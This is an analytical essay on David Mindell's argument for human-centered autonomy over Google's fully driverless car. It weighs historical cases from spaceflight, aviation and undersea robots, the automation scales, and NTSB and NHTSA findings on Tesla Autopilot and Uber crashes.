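# David Mindell's critique of driverless cars and his case for human-centered autonomy

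## Who David Mindell is and what Google was building in 2015

David Mindell is an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he argued that Google was wrong to pursue full autonomy, in which a car drives without anyone aboard having to watch the road or take over. He proposed human-centered autonomy instead, meaning automation that people can understand, direct and adjust while it runs. He based his argument on several decades of robots in the deep sea, in space and in the air, where by his account engineers kept promising full autonomy and then put people back into the system. Google's project later became Waymo, which has since tested his predictions in practice by running robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no driver aboard).

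### From deep-sea robots to Humatics

Mindell studied electrical engineering and literature at Yale. In 1988 he looked for work at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, which hired him as a junior engineer. The lab's cofounder, Robert Ballard, had found the wreck of the Titanic three years earlier. Its robot, Jason, worked on the seafloor at the end of a fiber-optic cable. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from his book, Mindell recalls that Jason had very little autonomy. It carried enough computing power to switch its lights and instruments on and off and do some housekeeping. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", a computer aboard the ship did the calculation.

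The people sat in a control van on the ship's deck. There was a pilot, an engineer and a navigator, a chief scientist who directed the dive from behind the pilot, and ten or twenty others who discussed what the cameras showed. They felt so present on the seafloor that when someone bumped their chair, they could briefly think the robot had hit a rock. Mindell often served as navigator. In a talk at Google in October 2015, he said he was less interested in "manned versus unmanned" than in where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when.

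He then did a doctorate in the history of technology at MIT and kept going to sea, designing sonar navigation for robots in very deep water. His history *Digital Apollo* (2008) is about the computers and software that flew the moon landings, and it gave him the idea for the later book. He found that Neil Armstrong had moved the computer to a less automated mode before touching down, rather than switching it off as legend has it.

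Mindell then spent a sabbatical year at the aircraft maker Aurora Flight Sciences, where, according to sUAS News' *Professor David Mindell Joins Aurora as Scholar-in-Residence* (2011), he was to study unmanned aircraft and the interfaces between them and their operators. He later worked with Aurora on a full-size cargo helicopter that could pick a landing zone and land there with no pilot. The Office of Naval Research paid for the project and wanted a marine on the ground to be able to work with the aircraft after fifteen minutes' training. The marines the team consulted, who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, hated the idea because the prospect of a ten-ton Black Hawk coming at them with nobody in it terrified them. So the engineers built the software around a few simple states that a bystander could predict, with the complicated algorithms inside them, and gave the marine a few commands: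 go away, abort, circle, choose another zone. The helicopter flew in a 2014 competition and, Mindell says, beat Lockheed Martin's entry.

That helicopter is probably the clearest working example of what Mindell wants from a car, though the marine and the helicopter had about a minute to select a landing zone, far longer than a driver usually gets to make a decision.

Mindell now holds two MIT chairs, one in the history of engineering and manufacturing and one in aeronautics and astronautics, and is a pilot with more than 1,000 flight hours. Around the time of the book, he founded Humatics, whose name combines "human" and "robotics". In its author note, his publisher describes the company as a maker of technologies that "render autonomy transparent, safe, and trustworthy", which is nearly how he words the goal he urges on other engineers. He closed his talk at Google by introducing Humatics,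 and he stood to gain if the industry took his advice. That interest doesn't explain where his argument came from, since *Digital Apollo* came out years before the company launched, and when MIT News later interviewed him about Humatics, its main project was precise navigation for subway trains. MIT's profile, *David A. Mindell*, still lists him as the company's executive chairman.

### Google's car

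Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 by fitting Toyotas and Lexuses with sensors and software, and made it public in October 2010. Shortly before the announcement, its chief executive, Eric Schmidt, told a conference "Your car should drive itself", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Google is testing self-driving cars* (2010). Google announced that its cars had covered 140,000 miles of California roads. Carnegie Mellon (2010), from which the Google engineer Chris Urmson was then on leave, specified that the cars had gone 140,000 miles with slight human help and a little over 1,000 with none.

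The project's early forecasts were cautious, but its claims soon became more optimistic. Sebastian Thrun, who started the project, first said that deployment was more than eight years away, which meant late 2018 at the earliest (Robohub, *Google' self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads*, 2010). By 2011 he was writing that the prototypes could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive". In 2012 Google released a video of Steve Mahan, a Californian with impaired vision, sitting in the driver's seat while the car took him to a Taco Bell and the dry cleaner's. Later that year Google's cofounder Sergey Brin said that you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people would have the same experience, which meant 2017 at the latest. *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy* (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, 2020) cites Thrun's 2011 claim, the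 video and Brin's forecast as examples of how early rhetoric set high expectations.

In May 2014 Google unveiled the design that Mindell criticized. Employees who used the test Lexuses had relaxed so much that they might have been no help in an emergency, and Google responded by designing a car that did not need a driver, the Associated Press reported in *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car* (2014). Google's announcement, *Just press go*, described a small two-seater with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. It had a top speed of 25 miles per hour, sensors that reached farther than two football fields, a screen that showed the route, and buttons to start and stop. The company planned to build about a hundred. Passengers would name a destination and have no other part in operating the car, according to Levin's *Google's driverless car* (2014).

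A year later the prototype was nearly ready for public roads, and Google showed it to reporters and neighbors on the roof of a building in Mountain View, an event that CityLab's *Google's New Self-Driving Car Is About to Hit the Streets* (2015) compared to a circus. California law still required that a person be able to drive, so the test cars had a removable steering wheel and pedals. Urmson, who by then led the project, told the radio program 99% Invisible in *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)* that a steering wheel makes people expect to do something with it. Removing it, he said, also removes the confusion over who is in control: "You get to remove a part of the system that you can't design." His personal goal was to finish by 2020, so that his two sons, the elder 11, would never need a driver's license.

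Passengers could still change the destination, tell the car to pull over, or press an emergency button that Urmson compared to the red one in an elevator. These controls did not let them drive the car, and nobody aboard had to watch the road.

The software already did some things better than people. On a test ride in one of the older Lexuses, the reporter Steve Henn and the Google staff were chatting when the car braked hard. A construction worker had flipped a handheld sign from "slow" to "stop", and everyone in the car had missed it.

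Most carmakers were moving more slowly. They sold driver assistance, systems that steer and brake while the driver supervises, and added features one at a time. Raj Rajkumar, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who also ran a self-driving company, described the likely sequence on the same program. Cruise control that adjusts its own speed would gain highway steering, then a mode for traffic jams, and so on for ten or twenty years, until the last step was so small that people would barely notice it. His prototype had driven from San Francisco to New York, and it beeped if the person behind the wheel looked away from the road.

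Mindell counted the carmakers as allies, but the alliance was loose. He told IEEE Spectrum that most of them were "pretty realistic" about adding automated features and letting drivers manage them, and he liked to quote the head of BMW, who said that people buy BMWs because they like driving. Mindell objected to the goal of removing the driver, whereas Rajkumar shared that goal with Urmson and disagreed with him about how to reach it. Tesla released an early version of its Autopilot driver assistance within days of the book's publication, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was predicting that owners would soon sleep on the way to their destinations.

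### Two scales of automation

Engineers rate how automated a machine is on two numbered scales, and a five on one means nearly the opposite of a five on the other.

Sheridan's scale is named after Tom Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, and dates back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated machines similar to those Mindell later worked on. It ranks the ways a person and a computer can share a decision, from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). If the decision is which route to take, at 1 the driver works it out alone. At 2 the computer lists all the options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it recommends one. At 5 it acts on its recommendation if the driver approves, and at 6 it acts unless the driver vetoes it in time. From 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for the driver.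 At 7 it always tells the driver what it did, at 8 it does so only if asked, at 9 only if it decides to, and at 10 it ignores the driver.

The original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, but later researchers applied it to whole systems, as Mindell does. This is a weakness because a car makes many decisions and can be at 10 for some and at 1 for others. Johnson and colleagues add that you can call almost any machine fully autonomous if you define its task narrowly enough. The criticism applies less to Mindell than to most people who cite the scale, because his ideal, the "perfect five", is a system whose user can move up and down the scale at will, rather than one with a fixed score.

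The SAE levels apply only to cars. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the industry, first issued them in January 2014. The current version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines each level by the roles that the designers expect the person and the system to play. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, describes the top of the range as "system drives, you ride".

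| SAE level | Who drives and who watches | Where | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does both | Anywhere | A car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane |
| 1 | The person does both, with help on either steering or speed | Wherever the driver judges it safe | Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the person must watch constantly | Wherever the driver judges it safe | Tesla's Autopilot on a highway |
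| 3 | The system does both, but the person must take over on request | Within set conditions | A car that creeps through a highway traffic jam while the person at the wheel reads email |
| 4 | The system does both; no driver is necessary | Within set limits | A robotaxi in one part of a city |
| 5 | The system does both; no driver is necessary | Anywhere a person could drive | A car that could take a sleeping family from a city garage to a snowbound cabin |

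Google's small prototype, which had a low speed limit and depended on detailed maps, was a Level 4 design. Thrun's phrase "anywhere a car can legally drive" describes Level 5. The level applies to whichever feature is running, so one car can pass through several levels in a single trip. Control then has to pass between the automation and a person. This is called the handover, and Level 3 depends on it working.

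Sheridan's scale and SAE's levels can rate the same system very differently. Automatic emergency braking acts without asking, and the driver finds out by feeling the car brake, so for that one decision it rates at least a 7 on Sheridan's scale. SAE doesn't count it as driving automation, because it lasts only a moment and doesn't change the driver's job, so a car with emergency braking and nothing else is at Level 0. Conversely, a robotaxi might offer its passenger three places to get out and wait for an answer, which is a 3 on Sheridan's scale, while driving at SAE Level 4 with nobody aboard watching the road. The ratings differ because Sheridan's scale ranks how a person and a machine share a task, while SAE's levels specify who must watch the road, and where. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 has no equivalent on Sheridan's scale, because it concerns only where the car can drive.

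Mindell's position also looks awkward when set against the SAE levels. He told his audience at Google that he would happily let a driver text. A Level 2 driver may not look away for that long, so he was asking for at least Level 3 and a handover that works.

Mindell argued that progress in cars should lead to automation that the driver can trust, understand and turn up or down. In the MIT News article *Robots and us*, he predicted that what he called Google's "utopian autonomy" would prove "more brittle" and "less functional". He accepted a good deal of automation, including systems that relieve drivers in traffic jams, lighten their workload in general and prevent collisions. He thought a car could be made never to hit anything without being fully autonomous, but he did not accept the idea of sleeping in the back while it drove down the highway.

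## Mindell's argument against removing the driver

Mindell's argument is mainly historical. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he told MIT News. "There are 40 years' worth of examples." He argues that engineers kept putting people back into their systems because nobody understands a task completely in advance, so the person on the spot has something to add. He also argues that people correct many small failures that never appear in crash statistics, so a car with no driver would have to work perfectly.

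### Three myths

In his talk at Google, Mindell read out three myths from the first chapter of his book. One was the myth of linear progress, the idea that machines develop from direct human operation, through remote control, to full autonomy. He quoted the political scientist Peter Singer, who had written that the technology itself was pushing people "out of the loop", and answered that there is no evidence of such a natural evolution. The newest undersea vehicles at Woods Hole were hybrids, which people sometimes steered and sometimes left to operate on their own. Alvin, the institution's three-person submarine, had recently received software that engineers first wrote for autonomous vehicles.

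The myth of replacement is the idea that a machine takes over a human job one for one. According to Mindell, researchers who study workplace automation have found that it tends to make the job more complex and often increases or redistributes the workload.

Mindell rejects the "myth of full autonomy", the idea that robots should operate entirely on their own. He thinks a machine that took no human direction would be useless. He used to say that only a rock is truly autonomous, until geologists reminded him that rocks are shaped by their surroundings too.

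These points alone don't count against Google's car. If technology has no natural direction, engineers are free to choose full autonomy, and Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that it is "up to us to choose". A car that goes where its passenger tells it also takes human direction. So Mindell needs the historical cases to show that full autonomy is a bad choice.

### What engineers planned and what they fielded

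The engineers who started work on Apollo's computer imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. By the time the lunar module was ready, its pilot could choose among three landing programs, which Al Ragsdale describes in *Apollo Lunar Landing GN&C Lessons Learned*. One landed automatically. Another left everything to the pilot, including the throttle, and NASA dropped it before Apollo 11 because simulations showed it was too much work. In the third, the pilot tilted the craft with a joystick and used a switch to change the rate of descent by one foot per second with each click, while the computer ran the engine. Every crew that landed on the moon used this shared mode, and NASA eventually deleted the other two to save memory.

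Ragsdale thinks Apollo 11 would probably have crashed if the computer had landed it. The computer's estimate of the craft's position was off by about four miles, and the craft was descending toward a steep-walled crater surrounded by car-sized boulders. Armstrong could see the boulders, which the computer could not detect.

This is good evidence for the perfect five, since the shared mode beat both extremes, but it is weaker evidence about cars in 2015. Ragsdale attributes many of the landing problems to primitive computers and says those limits no longer apply. Google's cars also had sensors that could detect obstacles, and Armstrong's computer did not.

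Mindell says Soviet spacecraft were more automated than Apollo because their analog computers were less advanced, and that NASA's digital computer allowed astronauts a more nuanced role. Soviet spacecraft did rely more on automation. The panel of Vostok, the first Soviet crewed spacecraft, had 4 switches, while that of its American counterpart, Mercury, had 56. But the historian Slava Gerovitch, in *Human-Machine Issues in the Soviet Space Program*, finds no single technical cause. Soviet designers said their bigger rockets could lift spare automatic equipment. Cosmonauts blamed engineers who came from rocketry and were not used to having a pilot. Others cited doctors' fears about how people would cope in orbit. Gerovitch, who had worked with Mindell on the history of the Apollo computer, thinks each explanation mostly reflects one side's position in an internal dispute.

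One of his details is awkward for Mindell's argument. The L1, designed to fly around the moon, was the first Soviet crewed craft with a digital computer, but its cosmonauts had no access to the computer. The control panel's designer called this a step backward for the crew. Since better computers gave American astronauts more control and Soviet cosmonauts less, the effect depended on what the designers wanted.

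The later Soviet record also moved in the opposite direction from the one Mindell describes. In August 1974 the automatic system on Soyuz 15 miscalculated the distance to a space station and accelerated when it should have braked. The crew had only been monitoring it and were not ready to take over quickly. Three years later the crew of Soyuz 25 tried to dock by hand and failed. They approached the station from an angle they had never seen in the simulator and mistook the docking port for the station's underside. Planners then made automatic docking the normal procedure and let cosmonauts take over only if it failed. Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that human judgment tempered autonomy in every one of the 30 to 40 examples in his book. In Soviet docking, with lives at stake, more of the work was automated, although the crew could still intervene.

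Airliners fit his account better. Mindell said at Google that some airlines were moving away from autoland, which lands a plane without the pilot touching the controls. They preferred head-up displays, which show the flight path and a guidance cue over the pilot's view of the runway. He considers autoland brittle and stressful, whereas the display lets the pilot follow the same procedure in any weather. The display is roughly a 4 on Sheridan's scale because the computer recommends a path and the pilot flies it.

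The space shuttle had both systems, and in 135 flights no crew used autoland to touch down. Ragsdale writes that on the third flight autoland brought the craft to about 125 feet, and the switch to manual control set off a severe oscillation. Because the oscillation began at the handover, the flight does not show whether autoland could have completed the landing.

Engineers had expected autonomous vehicles at sea to work alone. The vehicles communicated better than anyone had foreseen, and operators found them more useful when even a few bits per second passed between vehicle and ship. James Kinsey, an engineer who joined Mindell's old laboratory twenty years after him, wanted vehicles to follow faint traces in the water to hot springs on the seafloor. He came to think he had focused on the wrong kind of autonomy. Whatever he programmed in was an assumption about a place people had yet to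 explore, and when a vehicle suddenly wandered off to the southwest, nobody on the ship could tell whether it had broken down or made a decision.

Car travel differs from ocean exploration in one respect, because someone riding in a car on an errand wants an uneventful trip, while explorers go to sea to find what nobody expected.

Mindell cites the Predator, the US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft. He told Ben Guarino, in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, that its planners imagined it without even a ground station. After what Mindell called a "very expensive and painful evolution", the Air Force ended up needing more than 150 people on several continents to operate it. The figure is Mindell's own and covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many of those people had to act while the aircraft was flying. The example does show that a system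 planned to work without people can end up needing many of them, though in this case none were aboard.

### Whether the history applies to cars

In *Missing Engagement* (2015), the economist Robin Hanson complained that seventy-five days after Mindell's book came out, he had looked through dozens of reviews and found "no thoughtful response from the other side". Hanson was himself skeptical of rapid automation. He suggested that Mindell's opponents might think the past is no guide to automation, but he found it more plausible that intellectuals market their views as firms market products, without mentioning the competition.

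Readers then raised some of the missing objections in the comments. Several had not read the book and were responding to Mindell's interview on the EconTalk podcast, *David Mindell on Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015).

One objection was economic. A reader wrote that removing the pilot from an airliner would save little, so nobody has had much reason to make it acceptable, whereas a driverless car would be enormously valuable to people who cannot drive. The incentive is also stronger for taxis, because one or two passengers pay for a driver's whole time, while a hundred or more airline passengers share the cost of two pilots. If pilots stayed in cockpits partly because they were cheap relative to everything else, their presence is weak evidence of what engineers could achieve with a stronger incentive. I find it hard to extend this argument to the Predator, though, since its planners meant to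 do without a crew and could not.

Another reader argued that computers, unlike drivers, improve every year, and offered Mindell a bet at 2-to-1 odds that some company would be building more than 10,000 Level 4 cars a year before 2030. Mindell had already answered a version of this argument at Google. He said that an engineer in 1960 who heard about the computers to come would have expected them to make ships fully autonomous. The computers arrived, and people still intervene in all of these systems. That is a fair answer to anyone who relies on faster chips alone, but it is an argument from past cases, and Mindell acknowledged that he "could be proven wrong."

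Mindell also has a reason to think roads are harder to automate than the sky. He said engineers had worked out twenty years earlier how to make an aircraft take off, fly and land by itself, but had barely begun to work out how it could do so in airspace and at airports that other people were using. Cars are among other people almost all the time. But a car can stop when something fails, and an airliner at cruising height can't. Urmson told 99% Invisible that a Google car with a broken sensor or computer could pull over while another came for its passengers. This difference may explain why he felt comforted by having a pilot in a plane, as he also told the show, but still wanted to take the driver out of the car.

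### What the person on the spot can add

Mindell told IEEE Spectrum that full autonomy assumes engineers have completely understood the driving task and its environment before the trip begins. He put it more strongly to Guarino, saying that it amounts to claiming there is "absolutely nothing that the humans could add", even though they are physically there and at risk. Most of his argument depends on this premise, because it explains why the pattern in his examples should continue.

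A questioner at Google asked what a car should do if a person takes over and then brakes or swerves dangerously. Mindell replied that a car that overrules its driver only moves the judgment of what is dangerous from the person in the car to a group of people who sat around a table six months before. He granted that the group is probably not tired and has more time and brainpower, but its members cannot see the road. He mentioned a car from the Grand Challenge, a driverless race run by the US military's research agency. The car's engineers had to set 1,300 parameters by hand, and each setting was a judgment made in advance.

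This is right as a description of software, but the premise sets too high a standard for full autonomy. Google had to show that a car would do better overall without the passenger's help, counting bad interventions as well as good ones, not that a passenger could never add anything. In the test ride where a worker flipped a sign to "stop", the car noticed the change but everyone aboard missed it. Mindell also accepted fully autonomous vehicles on college campuses, military bases and other sites where conditions change little. So designers can know enough about a place for full autonomy without knowing everything about it. The remaining dispute is over how much of the road network they can know that well.

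Another objection, from a reader of Hanson's blog, was that Mindell's arguments were what one would expect from someone who knew mainly older AI, in which programmers write the rules. A system that learns from data can respond sensibly to a scene no engineer described, because it generalizes from many similar ones. This weakens the premise considerably but doesn't refute it, since the data also come from the past, and a learned system may fail when a scene resembles nothing it was trained on. Mindell said at Google that "a lot of tweaking and setting" still went on inside any AI system. The practical test is how often a car meets something truly new and whether it can then slow down or stop safely.

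### Small failures and the need for perfection

Crash reports record people's mistakes but not the ones they fix. On EconTalk, in a passage quoted by one of Hanson's readers, Mindell gave the examples of a knocked-over stop sign and a broken traffic light, which drivers manage to deal with. He told MIT News that airline pilots do the same, constantly making small corrections and even correcting air traffic controllers. Valentina Ponomareva, an engineer who trained as a cosmonaut, similarly writes in *Computing in the Soviet Space Program* that the pilot's skill made up for unreliable parts on Gemini, the American spacecraft that followed Mercury.

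Mindell therefore concludes that a car without a driver must meet a much higher standard. Google's cars would have to identify every nearby object correctly, use perfectly updated maps and avoid all software glitches. He said on EconTalk that with Google's approach "you have to solve the problem 100% perfectly to do it at all". He told IEEE Spectrum that even a tiny flaw, multiplied across all the driving in a country, could cause thousands of deaths.

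Readers objected that a driverless car only needs to be safer than human drivers. One pointed out that 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013, and argued that if fully autonomous cars killed 100 a year, they would be imperfect but obviously worth having. Another noted that drunk driving alone accounted for more than 10,000 deaths a year.

The readers' argument is stronger than Mindell's. He is right to reject the common claim that because human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes, removing drivers would prevent 90 percent of them. Removing drivers would also remove the corrections they make. But comparing crashes per mile accounts for this, because those corrections already lower the human crash rate, and a driverless car that cannot replace them will crash more often. Other drivers may complicate the comparison by avoiding a driverless car when it does something odd, which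 would improve its record. Mindell's remark that there was "no evidence that we're going to save lives yet" was reasonable in 2015, when no company had run driverless cars on a large scale, but robotaxis have since begun to provide the missing data.

Some people reject the comparison with human drivers altogether. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier presents an argument from drug trials, that a company whose new cancer drug killed patients could not excuse itself by saying that people die of cancer anyway. That is a good reason to investigate every death and to control how companies test on public roads, but not to prefer a human driver once the tests are done.

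### Three claims in one

Mindell tends to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that every machine depends on people somewhere, that someone must be able to intervene while it runs, and that this person should be in the car.

Mindell argues that every machine depends on people. He quotes a 2012 US Department of Defense report that says there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors. He finds that any machine that seems to act alone has a human wrapper, the people who instruct, monitor, maintain and recover it. When Guarino asked about the Roomba, a robotic vacuum cleaner, Mindell answered that it still needs maintenance and has to do the job people want.

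Mindell's argument requires very little for something to count as a human role. Guarino's interview turned to whether telling a car to take you home is part of a human wrapper. Mindell then asked whether you could change the route along the way, and concluded that "you pretty quickly end at some human role". If naming a destination counts as control, Google's prototype already had human control, and so does an elevator. One of Hanson's readers observed that you also have to put yourself and your luggage into the car. By that standard, the claim that a human role remains is true of every machine, so it cannot be an objection to any of them.

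The need for someone to be able to intervene during operation is a real constraint, and the history supports it well. Undersea vehicles stayed in contact with a ship, and Predators with crews on the ground. Soviet designers gave every critical system three independent means of control: automatic, from the ground, and manual. The Mars rovers show the limits of remote help, because a signal takes up to about 20 minutes to arrive and a rover has to handle anything more urgent by itself.

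The evidence that this person should be aboard is more mixed. Apollo and some Soviet flights support having someone aboard. In October 1969, the automatic approach system on Soyuz 8 failed about 1,000 meters from another spacecraft. While the cosmonauts waited for the ground's permission to steer by hand, the two craft drifted some 3,000 meters apart, and the crew lost the chance to complete the approach. When Alexei Leonov's spacesuit ballooned during the first spacewalk, in 1965, he lowered its pressure without asking anyone and got back inside.

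But these people were highly trained. Leonov had practiced on a spacewalk simulator more than 150 times, and the cosmonaut who first docked two Soyuz craft by hand had rehearsed it 800 times. Most drivers have no comparable training, and even airline crews can fail at a sudden handover, as the crash of Air France 447 showed. Mindell wants the person aboard because, he argues, someone on the scene and at risk notices things that others miss. But he also describes Predator crews as intensely engaged in what they see through the aircraft's cameras, though they sit far away and share none of its danger. The MIT News summary of his examples places the driver or pilot only "somewhere in the network". A taxi company could meet that condition with staff in an office, if they could help quickly enough.

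## Keeping the driver in control, and what Autopilot crashes show

Mindell's alternative to Google's car is the perfect five. When Guarino asked him what a five would look like in a car, he said the best setting on Sheridan's scale might be an 8 or 9 at one moment and a 2 or 3 at another, and the user should have every setting available. He thinks this is often a harder engineering problem than full autonomy, and he admits that nobody may ever solve it perfectly. Unlike a fully autonomous machine, which has to work at only one setting, a perfect five has to work at all of them, show the user which one is on, and make every change between them safe.

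### A helicopter that a bystander can direct

AACUS, the cargo helicopter Mindell worked on with Aurora, applies part of this idea. It scans the ground for a landing zone with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The marine waiting for the supplies may object to the spot, or may choose one that doesn't suit the helicopter.

Mindell told his audience at Google that the team began with a state machine, a diagram of the few states the aircraft can be in and what moves it between them. They generated both the marine's controls and the program that ran the mission from that diagram, so the simple states a marine could learn in 15 minutes were the same ones the software used, with the complex algorithms inside them. Mindell concludes that a good interface can't make up for unpredictable behavior in the machine, so engineers have to build predictability into its core.

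The marine had more time than a driver has. Unlike a driver, the marine was also expecting the helicopter and watching it, and the helicopter could circle while the marine thought.

### Driving in and out of the cloud

Mindell pictures autonomy for cars as an irregular three-dimensional cloud over a neighborhood. Inside the cloud, a car might hold its lane on a highway or join a fast convoy. Far from a cell tower, or in snow when ice covers the sensors, the car can do less and the driver has to do more. He would also let drivers decide whether a trip to the grocery store should favor speed, fuel economy or safety, because otherwise someone "behind closed doors" decides for them.

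The cloud example fits awkwardly with the idea of changing the level of automation at will. A driver who takes the wheel because they feel like driving has chosen the moment and is already paying attention. Armstrong also chose to change modes above the moon. The hard cases are the changes nobody chooses, as when ice blinds the sensors and the driver has to take over whether ready or not.

Mindell would let drivers text but not sleep. The distinction makes some sense, since a texting driver can respond to an alarm sooner than a sleeping one. But neither is watching the road, so the car itself has to detect trouble early. The sensors on Google's prototype reached a little over two football fields, a distance a car at 60 mph covers in about seven seconds. In that time a texting driver would have to look up, work out what was wrong and act. Leonard and colleagues, including Mindell, acknowledged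 in 2020 that at higher speeds sensors did not reach far enough to give a driver ample warning. Several companies were then planning Level 3 systems for low-speed driving, such as in highway traffic jams, where a car can simply stop.

### Why handovers fail

Air France 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is narrow. They had more than four minutes before the plane hit the water. Mindell says that one pilot pulled the stick back, which every beginner learns not to do in a stall, while the other pushed it forward.

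He puts much of the blame on the design. Programmers of unmanned aircraft know that a plane can fly for quite a while without airspeed readings by using a basic internal model of its flight. The airliner could therefore have held itself steady, or descended to a safe altitude, while the pilots worked out what had happened. He also criticizes the cockpit displays, which he says are there as much to shift liability as to explain what the system is doing. He accepts that the pilots' manual skills had faded because the autopilot did most of the flying.

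His main remedy is sensible, but it makes the handover safer by adding automation, so the plane's crew would have had to do less in the first minutes.

Drivers have less training than pilots and much less time to react. They also stop paying attention, as Google's test drivers did before the company gave up on driver assistance. In the 2013 trial, one of them, alone in the car, slept for 27 minutes at 60 mph on Highway 101. Leonard and colleagues object that Google never tried to build an interface that would hold drivers' attention as well as their phones do. That is a fair point, so the trial does not prove that good supervision is impossible. But at least one driver fell asleep despite knowing that he or she was testing an unfinished machine.

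The researcher Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts* quotes her description.

### Three deaths under supervision

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, has examined several deaths involving cars that steered themselves while a person was responsible for watching.

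On May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* blames the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods. According to the NTSB's full report, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed a warning to hold the wheel seven times, but the alarm never reached its second, louder chime, so he evidently did enough to silence it. His last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes before the crash. Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic and never registered the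 truck.

The investigators concluded that a hand on the wheel is a poor test of attention, because driving is a visual task. They also found that drivers could use Autopilot on roads that Tesla's manual warned against, and recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they are designed for. The NTSB made the same criticism after a Tesla went under another truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This is a problem for the perfect five as Mindell states it, because a driver who can turn the automation up at will can do so where it doesn't work. The cloud avoids this problem if the car enforces the boundary, but the driver then has less control.

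On March 23, 2018, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Tesla Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between a highway and an exit. The car hit a barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. It lists Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing cause. The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech* reports that Huang had told relatives his car could not handle this interchange on Autopilot. He had the kind of local knowledge that Mindell says a person on the spot can contribute, but it didn't help because he wasn't looking. When the board presented its findings, its chairman,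 Robert Sumwalt, told owners of such cars that "you can't text", which is one of the things Mindell hoped automation would allow.

Five days earlier, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's test cars had killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. This car was a self-driving prototype with an employee behind the wheel to take over when necessary. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system was designed not to use emergency braking to soften an imminent collision, and relied on the operator instead. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. In the previous three minutes she had glanced at her phone 23 times, according to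 the Rockefeller Foundation, and the phone was streaming a television show.

The Tempe crash supports Mindell's premise but undermines his remedy. Uber's engineers had left out something ordinary. Their software could not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as something a pedestrian might intend until Uber changed it after the crash. In Uber's own simulation, a later version braked in time to avoid the pedestrian. The operator had a clear view of the pedestrian for the whole 5.6 seconds but was not watching, even though Uber trained its operators for at least three weeks, partly with motorized dummies that stepped into the road. Uber had also made her job harder. According to the NTSB's full report, the company cut the crew from two people to one in the fall of 2017, and its managers rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

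### The Autopilot investigation and its aftermath

Three crashes can show how supervision fails but not how often. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, has looked at many more. It began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles, and closed the case in April 2024. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for instance because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off, and sorted the other 467 into three groups:

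| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The Tesla left a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering by accident and the car left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of these crashes were fatal and killed 14 people, all in the group that hit something ahead.

Most of the drivers in that group had time to act. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 it was five seconds or more. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. All the drivers in the group had met Tesla's test of attention. The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes the agency's earlier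 analysis of 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes, in which Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average.

The 111 accidental switch-offs point to a drawback of adjustable automation. Drivers can be wrong about which setting is on more often when a car has more settings. These drivers had turned the wheel hard enough to disengage the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on and maintained the car's speed. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the steering disengaging.

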